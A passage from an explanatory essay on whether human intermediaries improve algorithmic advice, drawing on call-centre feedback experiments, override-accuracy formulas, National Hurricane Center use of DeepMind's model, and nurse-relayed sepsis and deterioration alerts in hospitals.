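|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,882 | 11,212 |
| Manager wrote the feedback | 10,489 | 9,994 |

Employees who received AI-written feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received manager-written feedback. The AI reviewed the same number of calls as the managers but found about twice as many mistakes and suggested more corrections for each. Employees who thought the feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who thought it came from a manager, even when a manager had written it.

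A survey after the experiment also asked employees how much they trusted the quality of the feedback. Telling them the feedback came from an AI lowered their trust by 0.8 points, but having the AI actually write it raised trust by 4.7 points. Employees seem to have recognised good feedback whatever its label, though the label also had a smaller effect of its own.

The label also made employees more afraid of losing their jobs to AI, by 2.5 points on the survey's scale. A bank customer has no such fear, and neither does a manager reading a sales forecast, unless the manager suspects the forecast is a step towards automating their own job. The loss from naming the AI was clear among employees with three months or less in the job, but not detectable among those with more. Tong and colleagues think the longer-serving staff felt more secure, although none had been there for more than seven months.

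The most productive arrangement in the table is AI feedback deceptively presented as a manager's. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) summarises experiments that included an honest version, in which managers actually passed on the AI's feedback.

In the first experiment, 429 sales agents got training from either an AI or a human coach. Agents in the middle of the sales rankings benefited most from the AI coach. The weakest agents got more feedback than they could absorb, and the best were the most averse to taking it from an AI. In the second experiment, with 100 of the weakest agents, the researchers limited the amount of AI feedback, and performance improved substantially.

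In the third experiment, 451 weak and strong agents got feedback from the AI, from a human coach, or from managers who passed on the AI's findings. The last group outperformed the other two, and the weaker agents gained the most. Few other experiments have compared an algorithm's advice with and without an intermediary.

Luo and colleagues credit the managers' communication skills. For the strongest agents, who disliked taking feedback from an AI, the benefit may well have come from having a human messenger. The weakest agents' main problem was too much feedback, and managers may have left some out when explaining it in person. Comparing feedback from managers with shortened feedback from the AI would show how much of the benefit came from the human and how much from the editing. It would also help to know whether the managers corrected any of the AI's mistakes.

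A recent experiment suggests that a manager who only approves an AI's text gets less of this benefit. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* (Marót, Palcsó and Szabó, 2026), 192 Hungarian employees imagined receiving a performance review. They all read the same text but were given different descriptions of how the supervisor had produced it. The table shows their average answers to three of the questions on a seven-point scale.

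| How the supervisor produced the review | Willing to correct the mistake | Would ask the supervisor for help | Effect on the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 5.31 | 4.69 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 | 4.22 |
| Reviewed and approved AI text | 5.18 | 4.57 | 3.98 |
| Sent AI text unchanged | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.23 |

Employees felt clearly better about a supervisor who reviewed the AI's text than about one who sent it unchanged. They were more willing to ask for help, expected a better relationship and felt less distant. The 0.75-point difference in willingness to correct the mistake was not negligible, but it was not statistically significant in groups of only 44 and 56 people.

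The participants only imagined a supervisor, and just 64% could correctly say afterwards how the review had been produced. The differences were larger among those who could. People also may not do what they say they would, and Marót and colleagues had no measure of performance like the money collected in the call centre.

The two ways of combining human and AI did not differ significantly. But willingness to correct the mistake was significantly higher than with the unchanged AI text only when the supervisor had written the review first and then used AI to refine it. Employees may want to know that the supervisor thought about their work, and approving a finished text doesn't show that. A manager might have the same doubt about an analyst who forwards a model's forecast with a brief endorsement.

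### Hearing from the same person every week

These experiments lasted from a single session to a month at most. A manager may hear from the same analyst for years and will see some of the forecasts turn out wrong.

Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human over automated advice. After bad advice, however, people cut their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. An intermediary might therefore help a manager keep trusting a forecast after a bad week. That is useful if the model is sound and the errors were bad luck, but if the model has stopped working, the manager will take longer to notice.

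People can also reject a human's advice for reasons that don't apply to an algorithm. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a financial-market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which participants faced the same monetary risks with human and algorithmic advisers. When there was a risk of betrayal, they rejected the human experts' advice and earned 20% less, but they did not reject the algorithm's. A manager who suspects an analyst of skewing the figures to protect a budget might prefer to get them directly from the model.

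The benefit of a human messenger also depends on people believing the messenger is human. In another experiment, Zhang and Narayandas gave AI-written suggestions to customer service agents at a meal delivery company. The suggestions generally made the agents faster and their customers happier. But customers who had just been talking to a chatbot became unhappy when the human agent replied quickly, because they suspected they were still talking to the chatbot.

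## Does the intermediary make the advice more accurate?

If people follow advice more readily because a person delivers it, it matters whether that person improved the advice or made it worse. After revising the AI's assessments, the German bankers were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the AI.

### When an override pays off

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. A person forms an opinion, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. In the paper's data that person is also the decision-maker, but the formula works equally well for an intermediary who passes the final answer to someone else.

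final accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

- pH is the share of cases the person gets right alone.
- pAI is the share the AI gets right alone.
- HR, the hit rate, is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and the person was wrong.
- FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often the person switches when the AI is wrong and the person was right.

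The first term counts the cases that the person and the AI both get right from the start. The second counts the cases where the person is initially right and rejects incorrect advice, and the third counts those where the person is initially wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, and that the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

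Suppose that an intermediary is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and the intermediary wrongly gives in to 30% of the AI's mistakes. Out of 100 cases, both are right in 59.5. In another 10.5 only the intermediary is right, and holds on to the right answer in 7.35 of them. In 25.5 only the AI is right. If the intermediary switches in 60% of those, the total is

59.5 + 7.35 + 15.3 = 82.2%

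which is far better than the intermediary alone but worse than the AI. With a hit rate of 80%, the last term becomes 20.4 and the total 87.3%, which beats the AI. The break-even hit rate is about 71%.

As with the reversed sepsis alerts, more than half of the intermediary's changes have to be correct for the advice to become more accurate. At a hit rate of 60%, the intermediary corrects 7.35 of the AI's wrong answers in every 100 cases but makes 10.2 right answers wrong. At 80%, the intermediary corrects the same number and makes only 5.1 right answers wrong.

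The rule gets harder to satisfy as the AI improves, because the intermediary has fewer mistakes to catch and is more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and the intermediary's skill stays the same, the break-even hit rate rises to about 91%.

Assuming independence is also optimistic, because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Suppose the intermediary is still right 70% of the time overall but only 50% of the time when the AI is wrong. The break-even hit rate in the original example then rises from 71% to 77%.

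### What people do when they disagree with an AI

Berger and colleagues applied the formula to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

People disagreed with the AI about a third of the time, and when they did, they mostly kept their own answer. They rejected the AI's advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong.

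Only the AI was right in roughly 21 of every 100 cases, and people kept their wrong answer in about 14 of them. Only the person was right in about 13, and people kept their answer in about 10 of those. On these averages, people with AI advice were three or four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. They would have matched it by accepting about half of the correct advice they disagreed with.

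People can benefit less than they could from an AI's advice because they reject it too often or because they can't tell good advice from bad, and these problems need different remedies. In a task about fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done better by accepting its advice more often. In a task about whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting its advice more often would not have been enough. They needed to get much better at recognizing the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong.

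An AI can help an intermediary decide when to override it by being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave people advice from several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Each 0.1 increase in the AUC improved the joint result of the person and the AI by about two percentage points, measured against whichever did better alone. So confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones can improve an intermediary's overrides even when the AI's accuracy stays the same.

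### Judging the case before seeing the output

Berger and colleagues propose a different arrangement called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case.

Bringing in a second person improved accuracy over ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 overall. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had already committed to another answer. The second person rejected the AI's mistakes less often than those people did, only 47% of the time, but the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

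In the worked example, if both people are right 70% of the time, the arrangement gives

59.5 + 10.5 × 0.7 + 25.5 × 0.7 = 84.7%

which is just short of the AI alone. If the second person is a senior colleague who is right 80% of the time, the result is 88.3%. Berger and colleagues likewise suggest saving the best people for the disagreements. In their data, these came up in 22% of cases in the easiest task to staff and 49% in the hardest, so the second person is a real expense.

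The researchers simulated this arrangement by taking answers that people had given without AI help and combining them afterwards in every possible pair. A real second person would presumably know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care over the case or guess which answer came from the AI.

Some datasets also included versions in which the AI explained its answer. The confirmation tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where the second person had as much trouble as the first. Among expert dermatologists, advice with explanations worked no better than plain advice.

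An analyst who reports a monthly sales forecast could easily adopt the first half of this method by writing down a figure before looking at the model's. The company could then work out the analyst's hit rate and false alarm rate from the record. The nurses at Duke would have found this much harder. They opened a patient's record because the card had turned red, so they already knew the model's answer. To judge independently, they would also have had to read the records of patients the model had not flagged, and the hospital had introduced the model partly to avoid that.

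### Does a person with an AI beat the AI alone?

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), the newest synthesis of the evidence, is an automated meta-analysis that updates as new studies appear. It measures differences in g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect. But across the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

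The same team's 2024 meta-analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23. The intervals are wide, so the difference between the two years' estimates may mean little, but newer AI has not eliminated the shortfall.

Results vary widely around these averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the 2024 results depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. The formula predicts this pattern, since a weaker partner has more right answers to spoil. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

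People often have something to add to the AI's output, so the shortfall seems to come from how they use it. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), researchers have repeatedly produced judgements more accurate than those of people or AI alone by collecting independent judgements from each and combining them statistically. The losses appear when people see the AI's output and then decide what to do with it, as most intermediaries do.

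Most of these experiments use short sessions, though, and participants may never learn how their overrides turned out. Weather forecasters work with models throughout their careers and get a score for every forecast.

### How forecasters turn models into a hurricane forecast

At the US National Hurricane Center, forecasters read the output of a dozen or more models and write one official forecast. While a storm is active, the centre issues a new forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and maximum wind at eight points between 12 hours and five days ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

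The forecasters have about three hours to write the forecast, and the big physics-based models are too slow for that. The noon run of the main American model finishes at about 4 p.m., an hour after the forecast based on noon conditions goes out. So forecasters use the 6 a.m. run, which software shifts to match the storm's position at noon.

Forecasters also have automatic blends of the models. The best known, HCCA, weights several models by their past performance and corrects their usual errors. Forecasters compare the models and blends with satellite images and measurements from aircraft flying through the storm, and decide how far to trust each model. A forecaster who moves the track away from the models is overriding them. After the season, the centre compares every forecast with what the storm did.

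In 2025 the centre used AI models in its operations for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. That model learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

### Two seasons against DeepMind's model

The table gives average errors from the 2025 season, in nautical miles for the storm's position ("track") and in knots for its maximum wind ("intensity").

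| 2025 season | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 |
| Atlantic track, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 |
| Atlantic intensity, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 |
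| Eastern Pacific intensity, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 |

The model predicted storm tracks more accurately than forecasters did for much of the forecast period. In the Atlantic, its errors were 15 to 18% smaller between one and three days ahead, a bigger advantage than Cangialosi and colleagues suggest when they call it slightly better at short range. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate from two days onwards. Forecasters predicted intensity as accurately as the model in the Atlantic and more accurately at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

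These results conflict with the claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is the most skilful and surpasses any individual model, though that was a fair summary of earlier years. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the official Atlantic track forecasts for 2024 set accuracy records at every lead time, so the forecasters had not got worse when DeepMind's model overtook them.

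It is unfair to compare forecasters with the model that turned out to be best in 2025, because before the season nobody knew which of a dozen models that would be, and the new one had no track record. The samples are also small. The eastern Pacific comparison includes only 49 five-day track forecasts, many of them for the same storms.

By 2026 the forecasters knew how good DeepMind's model was, but its track forecasts were still better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were roughly as accurate as the official ones, and the HCCA blend had the best intensity forecasts. These figures, which cover the season through 6 September, come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, and appear in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the station's hurricane specialist, Michael Lowry.

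In October, Hurricane Isaias struck Florida near Destin. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the physics-based models had favoured a landfall farther west and were a day or more late, while three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the timing to within a few hours. Preliminary figures after the storm still put the model ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans. The Atlantic evidence for 2026 is thin because Isaias was the only hurricane among ten named storms there, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

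The HCCA blend is a better baseline than DeepMind's forecast for measuring what the forecasters add to the official forecast, because the forecasters start from many models and HCCA uses software to combine much of the same guidance. In 2025 the forecasters' three-day track errors were 7 or 8% smaller than HCCA's. This apparent gain from human judgement may be partly due to the forecasters being able to look at DeepMind's output, since the centre added DeepMind's model to some of its blends only in 2026.

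Blending may also explain why the forecasters trailed DeepMind. Averaging usually helps because different models' errors partly cancel, but it can hurt when one model is much better than the others. If two forecasts have independent errors and no bias, a simple average beats the better one only when the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. In three-day forecasts for the eastern Pacific, the main American model's average error was 78 nautical miles, about 1.7 times DeepMind's. Forecasters don't use a simple average, and real models' errors are correlated, but forecasters who still blend models as they did when the models were closer in accuracy may now give too much weight to the weaker ones.

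### Where the forecasters still add something

The forecasters get their best results during rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum wind increases by at least 30 knots in a day. For these cases in the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had smaller intensity errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best for the first 36 hours, but some blends and regional models did better after that.

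For storms that did intensify rapidly, Cangialosi and colleagues also report a score called the critical success index:

hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

The score excludes correct predictions that nothing will happen, which would be easy to make most of the time. The official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans. DeepMind's model was in use for only the last of the three seasons, so this result mainly shows that the official forecasts beat older models.

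Aircraft measurements may be part of the reason. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026), an AFP report, the centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, argued that the specialist matters more than ever because an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. He also said that individual models can change their projections wildly from one run to the next, so specialists have to judge which ones best capture a given storm.

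If Brown is right about the aircraft data, forecasters have private information in the sense used earlier, though perhaps only for the few hours until the next model run. The season's figures offer some support. Between 2021 and 2025, the official track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues believe the extra aircraft observations were the reason. But those observations also go into the models, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of forecasters seeing the data themselves from the benefit of the models using it.

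This is field evidence that experts can improve on models at a particular task, and weaker evidence that private information lets them do it. If forecasters logged why they departed from the guidance, the centre could score changes based on an aircraft report separately from those based on a general feel for the storm.

### Accuracy and steadiness

Forecasters also depart from the models even when they expect this to make the forecast somewhat less accurate. Lowry explains that they prefer to change the forecast gradually, because officials planning an evacuation find it hard to act on a track that swings back and forth every six hours.

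Suppose a model moves a storm's track 80 miles east in one run, and the forecaster moves the official track half the remaining distance at each update. If the shift is real, the official track is 40 miles short at first, 20 miles short six hours later and 10 miles short after 12 hours. If the shift was an error and the model reverses it, the official track has moved only 40 miles instead of 80.

The method therefore improves accuracy when most jumps are blips and reduces it when most are real. Waiting is hardest to defend when the forecaster already thinks a shift is real, because the forecaster is then publishing an official number that they expect to revise in a known direction. An emergency manager who knew that might want to act on the full shift at once.

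For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to western Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall than the official forecast. But the model's forecasts jumped around before settling on a more easterly track, while the official forecast moved east steadily. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track faster. Someone who had to decide when to issue warnings might reasonably pick the forecasters despite their larger average error.

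### From a track to an evacuation order

The discussion so far concerns the accuracy of the forecast. An intermediary can also explain what the forecast means for the person who has to act on it, and could do this well without changing the model's forecast.

Michael Brennan, director of the National Hurricane Center, describes part of the job as translating the forecast "into the hazard space", meaning the dangers people will face (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, NPR). Emergency managers have further intermediaries. FEMA's fact sheet *Operational Decision Support* (2024) describes two liaison officers who work full time alongside the forecasters. When a storm threatens, they run video briefings for federal, state and local officials and help them apply the forecast to their evacuation plans.

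The National Hurricane Center's training slides, *Inland Hurricane Preparation in Practice*, list what those officials ask besides where the storm is going: how confident the forecasters are, what else could happen, and how the timing of the forecast fits the timing of an evacuation. A National Weather Service directive (2024) describes HURREVAC, a program that helps with the timing question by combining the forecast and models of coastal flooding with clearance times, the hours a community needs to get people out. Regional staff who know the area join the team at the centre during a threat.

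Suppose a county needs 30 hours to evacuate and the forecast predicts dangerous winds in 54 hours. Officials then have 24 hours to decide. If the next forecast brings the winds forward by 12 hours, officials lose half of that time, although the storm's track on the map may hardly have moved. By the data-processing argument, a briefing that does this subtraction adds no information about where the storm will go. But the officials also need to know about roads and residents, and the liaison team has information on both.

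Nobody scores the briefings given to emergency managers the way the centre scores its forecasts. FEMA says that the team's support "reinforces confidence" in emergency managers' decisions, but a confident manager can still order an evacuation too late. DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks is therefore a reason to give its output more weight in the official forecast, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should brief the county.

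Explaining can even mean leaving out good information. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an algorithm chooses which of three test results a doctor sees. A person preparing a briefing faces the same choice. Each test has a true weight in predicting the illness, which the doctor may misjudge. Showing a result adds the square of the doctor's mistake about the weight to the average squared error, while hiding it adds the square of the true weight. Hiding a result therefore gives a more accurate prediction when the doctor's mistake is larger than the true weight.

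| Test | True weight | Doctor's belief | Error if shown | Error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so much that hiding it reduces the error from 0.2525 with all three tests to 0.0925 with only the second and third.

If test 1 is hidden, the doctor never learns how much weight to give it. If one use is enough to learn a test's true weight, showing all three tests causes a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards. Hiding test 1 causes a loss of about 0.09 for every patient, which adds up to more by the third. An analyst who reports to the same manager every month should probably show a figure the manager may misread and explain it. A forecaster has a better case for leaving such a figure out, because a county official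 may face only one or two major hurricanes in a career.

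## Does relaying alerts through nurses change what hospitals do?

Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether an intermediary changes what people do with an algorithm's output, because they record when a patient got antibiotics and whether the patient survived. A county's evacuation order is harder to trace back to a briefing. Duke's program predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of about 21 million sepsis deaths in 2021. Clinical deterioration is a broader term for a hospital patient worsening so much that they may need intensive care or die.

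Speed matters in both cases. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4 to 7% increase in an adult's risk of death for each hour antibiotics are delayed.

### Choosing who gets the alert

A hospital can send an alert to the physician, to the nurse at the bedside, or to a dedicated nurse who screens it first. Most treatments require a physician's order. But in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) write that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may miss an alert that appears only in an open chart.

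The other worry is alert fatigue, which sets in when staff get so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested a widely used commercial model in two county emergency departments, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Half of the correct alerts came after the sepsis had begun. A nurse can spare physicians many of the false alarms, but relaying the late alerts delays them further.

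There is also a case for bypassing bedside staff. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that hospitals usually fail to rescue deteriorating patients because they rely on one person at the bedside to raise the alarm. Safety-critical industries avoid this by building in redundancy, and a hospital could do the same by automatically notifying a senior clinician elsewhere.

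Whether nurse screening gets more patients treated early depends on how many correct alerts nurses pass on and how often physicians act on nurses' calls compared with direct alerts. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are correct, as at Duke, and that physicians act on half of the correct alerts they receive directly. Ten patients with sepsis would then get early treatment. If nurses screened the alerts first and passed on 18 of the 20 correct ones, and physicians acted on 80% of those calls, about 14 patients would get early treatment. If physicians acted on fewer than 56% of those calls, screening would lead to fewer early treatments than direct alerts.

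Hospitals seldom publish these rates. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed 275 publications, relying mostly on abstracts, and found measures of workflow or staff response in only 13.

### San Diego's emergency nurses

In December 2022, UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments. If a patient differs too much from those in its training data, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no alert, which reduces false alarms.

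The alert goes to the patient's nurse through the electronic record. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, explain that it shows the risk score with the measurements that contributed most to it, much like the "top three" that a Dutch intelligence officer had asked for. The nurse then chooses one of three responses:

- no infection suspected
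- sepsis treatment or tests already in progress
- will notify the physician immediately.

Nurses chose to notify the physician for about 55% of alerts. They closed 5.9% without choosing a response, so they stopped the remaining 39% or so for one of the first two reasons. These figures are based on what nurses clicked, and some who chose to notify the physician may not have made the call.

Kwong and colleagues attribute the low dismissal rate to how carefully the hospital consulted staff. A simpler explanation is that there were too few alerts to tire anyone. The two departments had about 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse.

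Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They fitted a statistical model to the earlier period and used it to predict what would have happened without COMPOSER. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, against a predicted 11.4%. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

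The size of that benefit depends heavily on the model's prediction. Mortality was 10.3% before the launch and fell by only 0.8 points, or about nine lives. The other 1.1 points come from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction could well be right, since it accounts for the season and how ill the patients were, but nobody can check it. The reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Kwong and colleagues suggest that patients at the other hospital, which takes the most complex cases, may have had too many other illnesses for prompt treatment to save them.

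Treatment also improved. All the recommended steps for sepsis were completed for 53.4% of patients, against a predicted 48.4%, and 84.6% received timely antibiotics, against a predicted 82.8%. The antibiotic difference is at most 21 extra patients out of 1,152. If 22 more patients survived, those extra timely doses can't be the main reason unless nearly every one saved a life. Patients may have benefited from getting antibiotics in the first hour instead of the third, which the measure would not show, or from better use of fluids.

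### Did the nurses' calls bring antibiotics sooner?

Boussina and colleagues propose that the nurses' calls were part of how the alerts worked, because patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify the physician. For a typical 80-year-old man, their regression gives 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify the physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection.

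But nurses decided whom to call about, and they presumably called about the patients who looked most infected. Physicians would probably have treated those patients sooner even without a call. The regression adjusts for age, sex, other illnesses, organ function and how busy the department was, but not for how the patient looked to the nurse.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that half of the patients have obvious sepsis and get antibiotics after 6 hours, while the rest have subtle sepsis and get them after 14. Nurses call about 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the subtle ones, which makes 55% overall. The average time to antibiotics is then

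with a call: (0.8 × 6 + 0.3 × 14) ÷ 1.1 = 8.2 hours

without a call: (0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 14) ÷ 0.9 = 12.2 hours

Patients whose nurse called get antibiotics four hours sooner, although in this example the calls have no effect at all.

The results for the third response, that treatment or tests were already in progress, also support this conclusion. The same regression gives about 8.5 hours for these patients. They got antibiotics almost as early as the patients the nurse escalated, although the nurse had seen no need to call.

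Some of the 6.8-hour gap could also reflect harm from nurses screening alerts, rather than a benefit of relaying them. Everyone in this analysis turned out to have sepsis, so every answer of "no infection suspected" was wrong, and those answers may have kept correct alerts from physicians.

Comparing nurses who escalate most alerts with nurses who escalate few could separate these explanations, provided that both groups see similar patients. But each nurse in San Diego got only about eight alerts in the whole period, too few to tell a cautious nurse from one who happened to have sicker patients.

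Studies of clinicians who confirm alerts themselves have the same weakness. Azamfirei and colleagues describe a study of TREWS, another sepsis warning system, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may have been quicker to confirm alerts about patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

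### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The largest programme of this kind has two nurses between the algorithm and the physician. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) studied its introduction at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Every hour, a logistic regression estimated each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, an off-site nurse got an alert and reviewed the patient's record. That nurse contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and called the physician.

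Ward staff at the hospitals in the main analysis never saw the scores. Two pilot hospitals had shown them to clinicians every six hours, but Escobar and colleagues left those hospitals out of the main analysis because they worked differently. The study therefore does not compare relaying alerts through nurses with showing scores directly to clinicians.

The hospitals started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert after the start with patients whose records would have triggered one had the programme been running. The comparison covered 15,487 hospital stays with the programme and 28,462 without it. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients with the programme and 20.4% of those without it had died. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and for trends over time,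 the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% interval 10 to 22%).

The order in which hospitals joined was mostly not random, so Escobar and colleagues could not rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture. Patients who never triggered an alert provide a partial check, since a general improvement should have helped them too. Their risk of death was only 3% lower, and the confidence interval includes no change. This suggests that the programme made the difference, unless the general improvement helped only the sickest patients. The evidence is weaker for intensive care admissions, which fell by 9% among patients with alerts but also by 6% among those without.

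It is unclear what anyone did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs. Fewer patients died without a referral for palliative care, but such referrals are unlikely to lower mortality.

Relaying alerts through nurses was only one part of the programme. Hospitals also had rapid response nurses on duty at all hours with no patients of their own, and standard procedures for rescue. The remote nurses who relayed the alerts kept following each patient to make sure that staff completed the steps. Kaiser Permanente attributes the results to all of these measures as well as to the software.

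### Two older trials in St Louis

Only two of the randomised trials covered here tested relaying alerts through nurses and reported the results by route. Both were run at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis more than a decade ago, on the same eight wards and with the same early model, a logistic regression on 36 measurements.

*A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2011 experiment that randomly assigned four wards to get alerts and four to go without. Alerts went to the pager of the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and telephone the physician.

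In 2013, Kollef, Chen and colleagues sent the alerts to a rapid response nurse who had no other duties and had to respond within 20 minutes (*A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts*, 2014). This time they randomised individual patients. In both trials, the computer also recorded alerts for the control group without showing them to anyone.

| | Charge nurse alerted | No alert sent | Response nurse alerted | No alert sent |
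|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2011 | 2011 | 2013 | 2013 |
| Patients | 1,194 | 1,159 | 286 | 285 |
| Moved to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

Neither route had a detectable effect on intensive care or deaths. Bailey and colleagues thought this might be because they relied on nurses to make telephone calls and didn't tie the alert to any specific treatment. Their result doesn't flatly contradict Kaiser's, since a rough calculation from the number of deaths gives a range from 17% fewer deaths to 34% more, which just includes Kaiser's 16% reduction.

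The second trial shows that an alert may change little. The response nurse called the physician for 28.7% of patients with alerts and 19.6% of control patients, so the alerts led to extra calls for only about nine patients in 100. Even if each extra call had cut a patient's risk of dying from 8% to 4%, mortality in the whole group would have fallen by less than 0.4 percentage points. A trial would need roughly 80,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably, and this one had fewer than 300.

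Patients in the alert group also left hospital a day sooner on average (8.4 days against 9.4), and more of them had their heart rhythm or oxygen monitored. But fewer got new antibiotics (32.2% against 42.5%), which Kollef and colleagues could not explain.

Together, these trials come closest to changing who receives the alerts while keeping the model the same. The comparison between them is very weak, because the years, the methods of randomising and the hospital's usual care all differed. The response team was getting far more calls by 2013 than in 2009, so control patients may have had better care than before. If the two mortality results are taken at face value, sending alerts to the response nurse instead of the charge nurse could have halved deaths or raised them by two-thirds.

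### Leaving out the bedside nurse

Some hospitals send alerts directly to a response team instead of through nurses. At a hospital in Riyadh, ward nurses used to measure vital signs, work out a warning score by hand and call the team if the score was high. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022) report in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* that after a wireless network began sending the measurements and scores straight to the team, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient-days and patients went home sooner.

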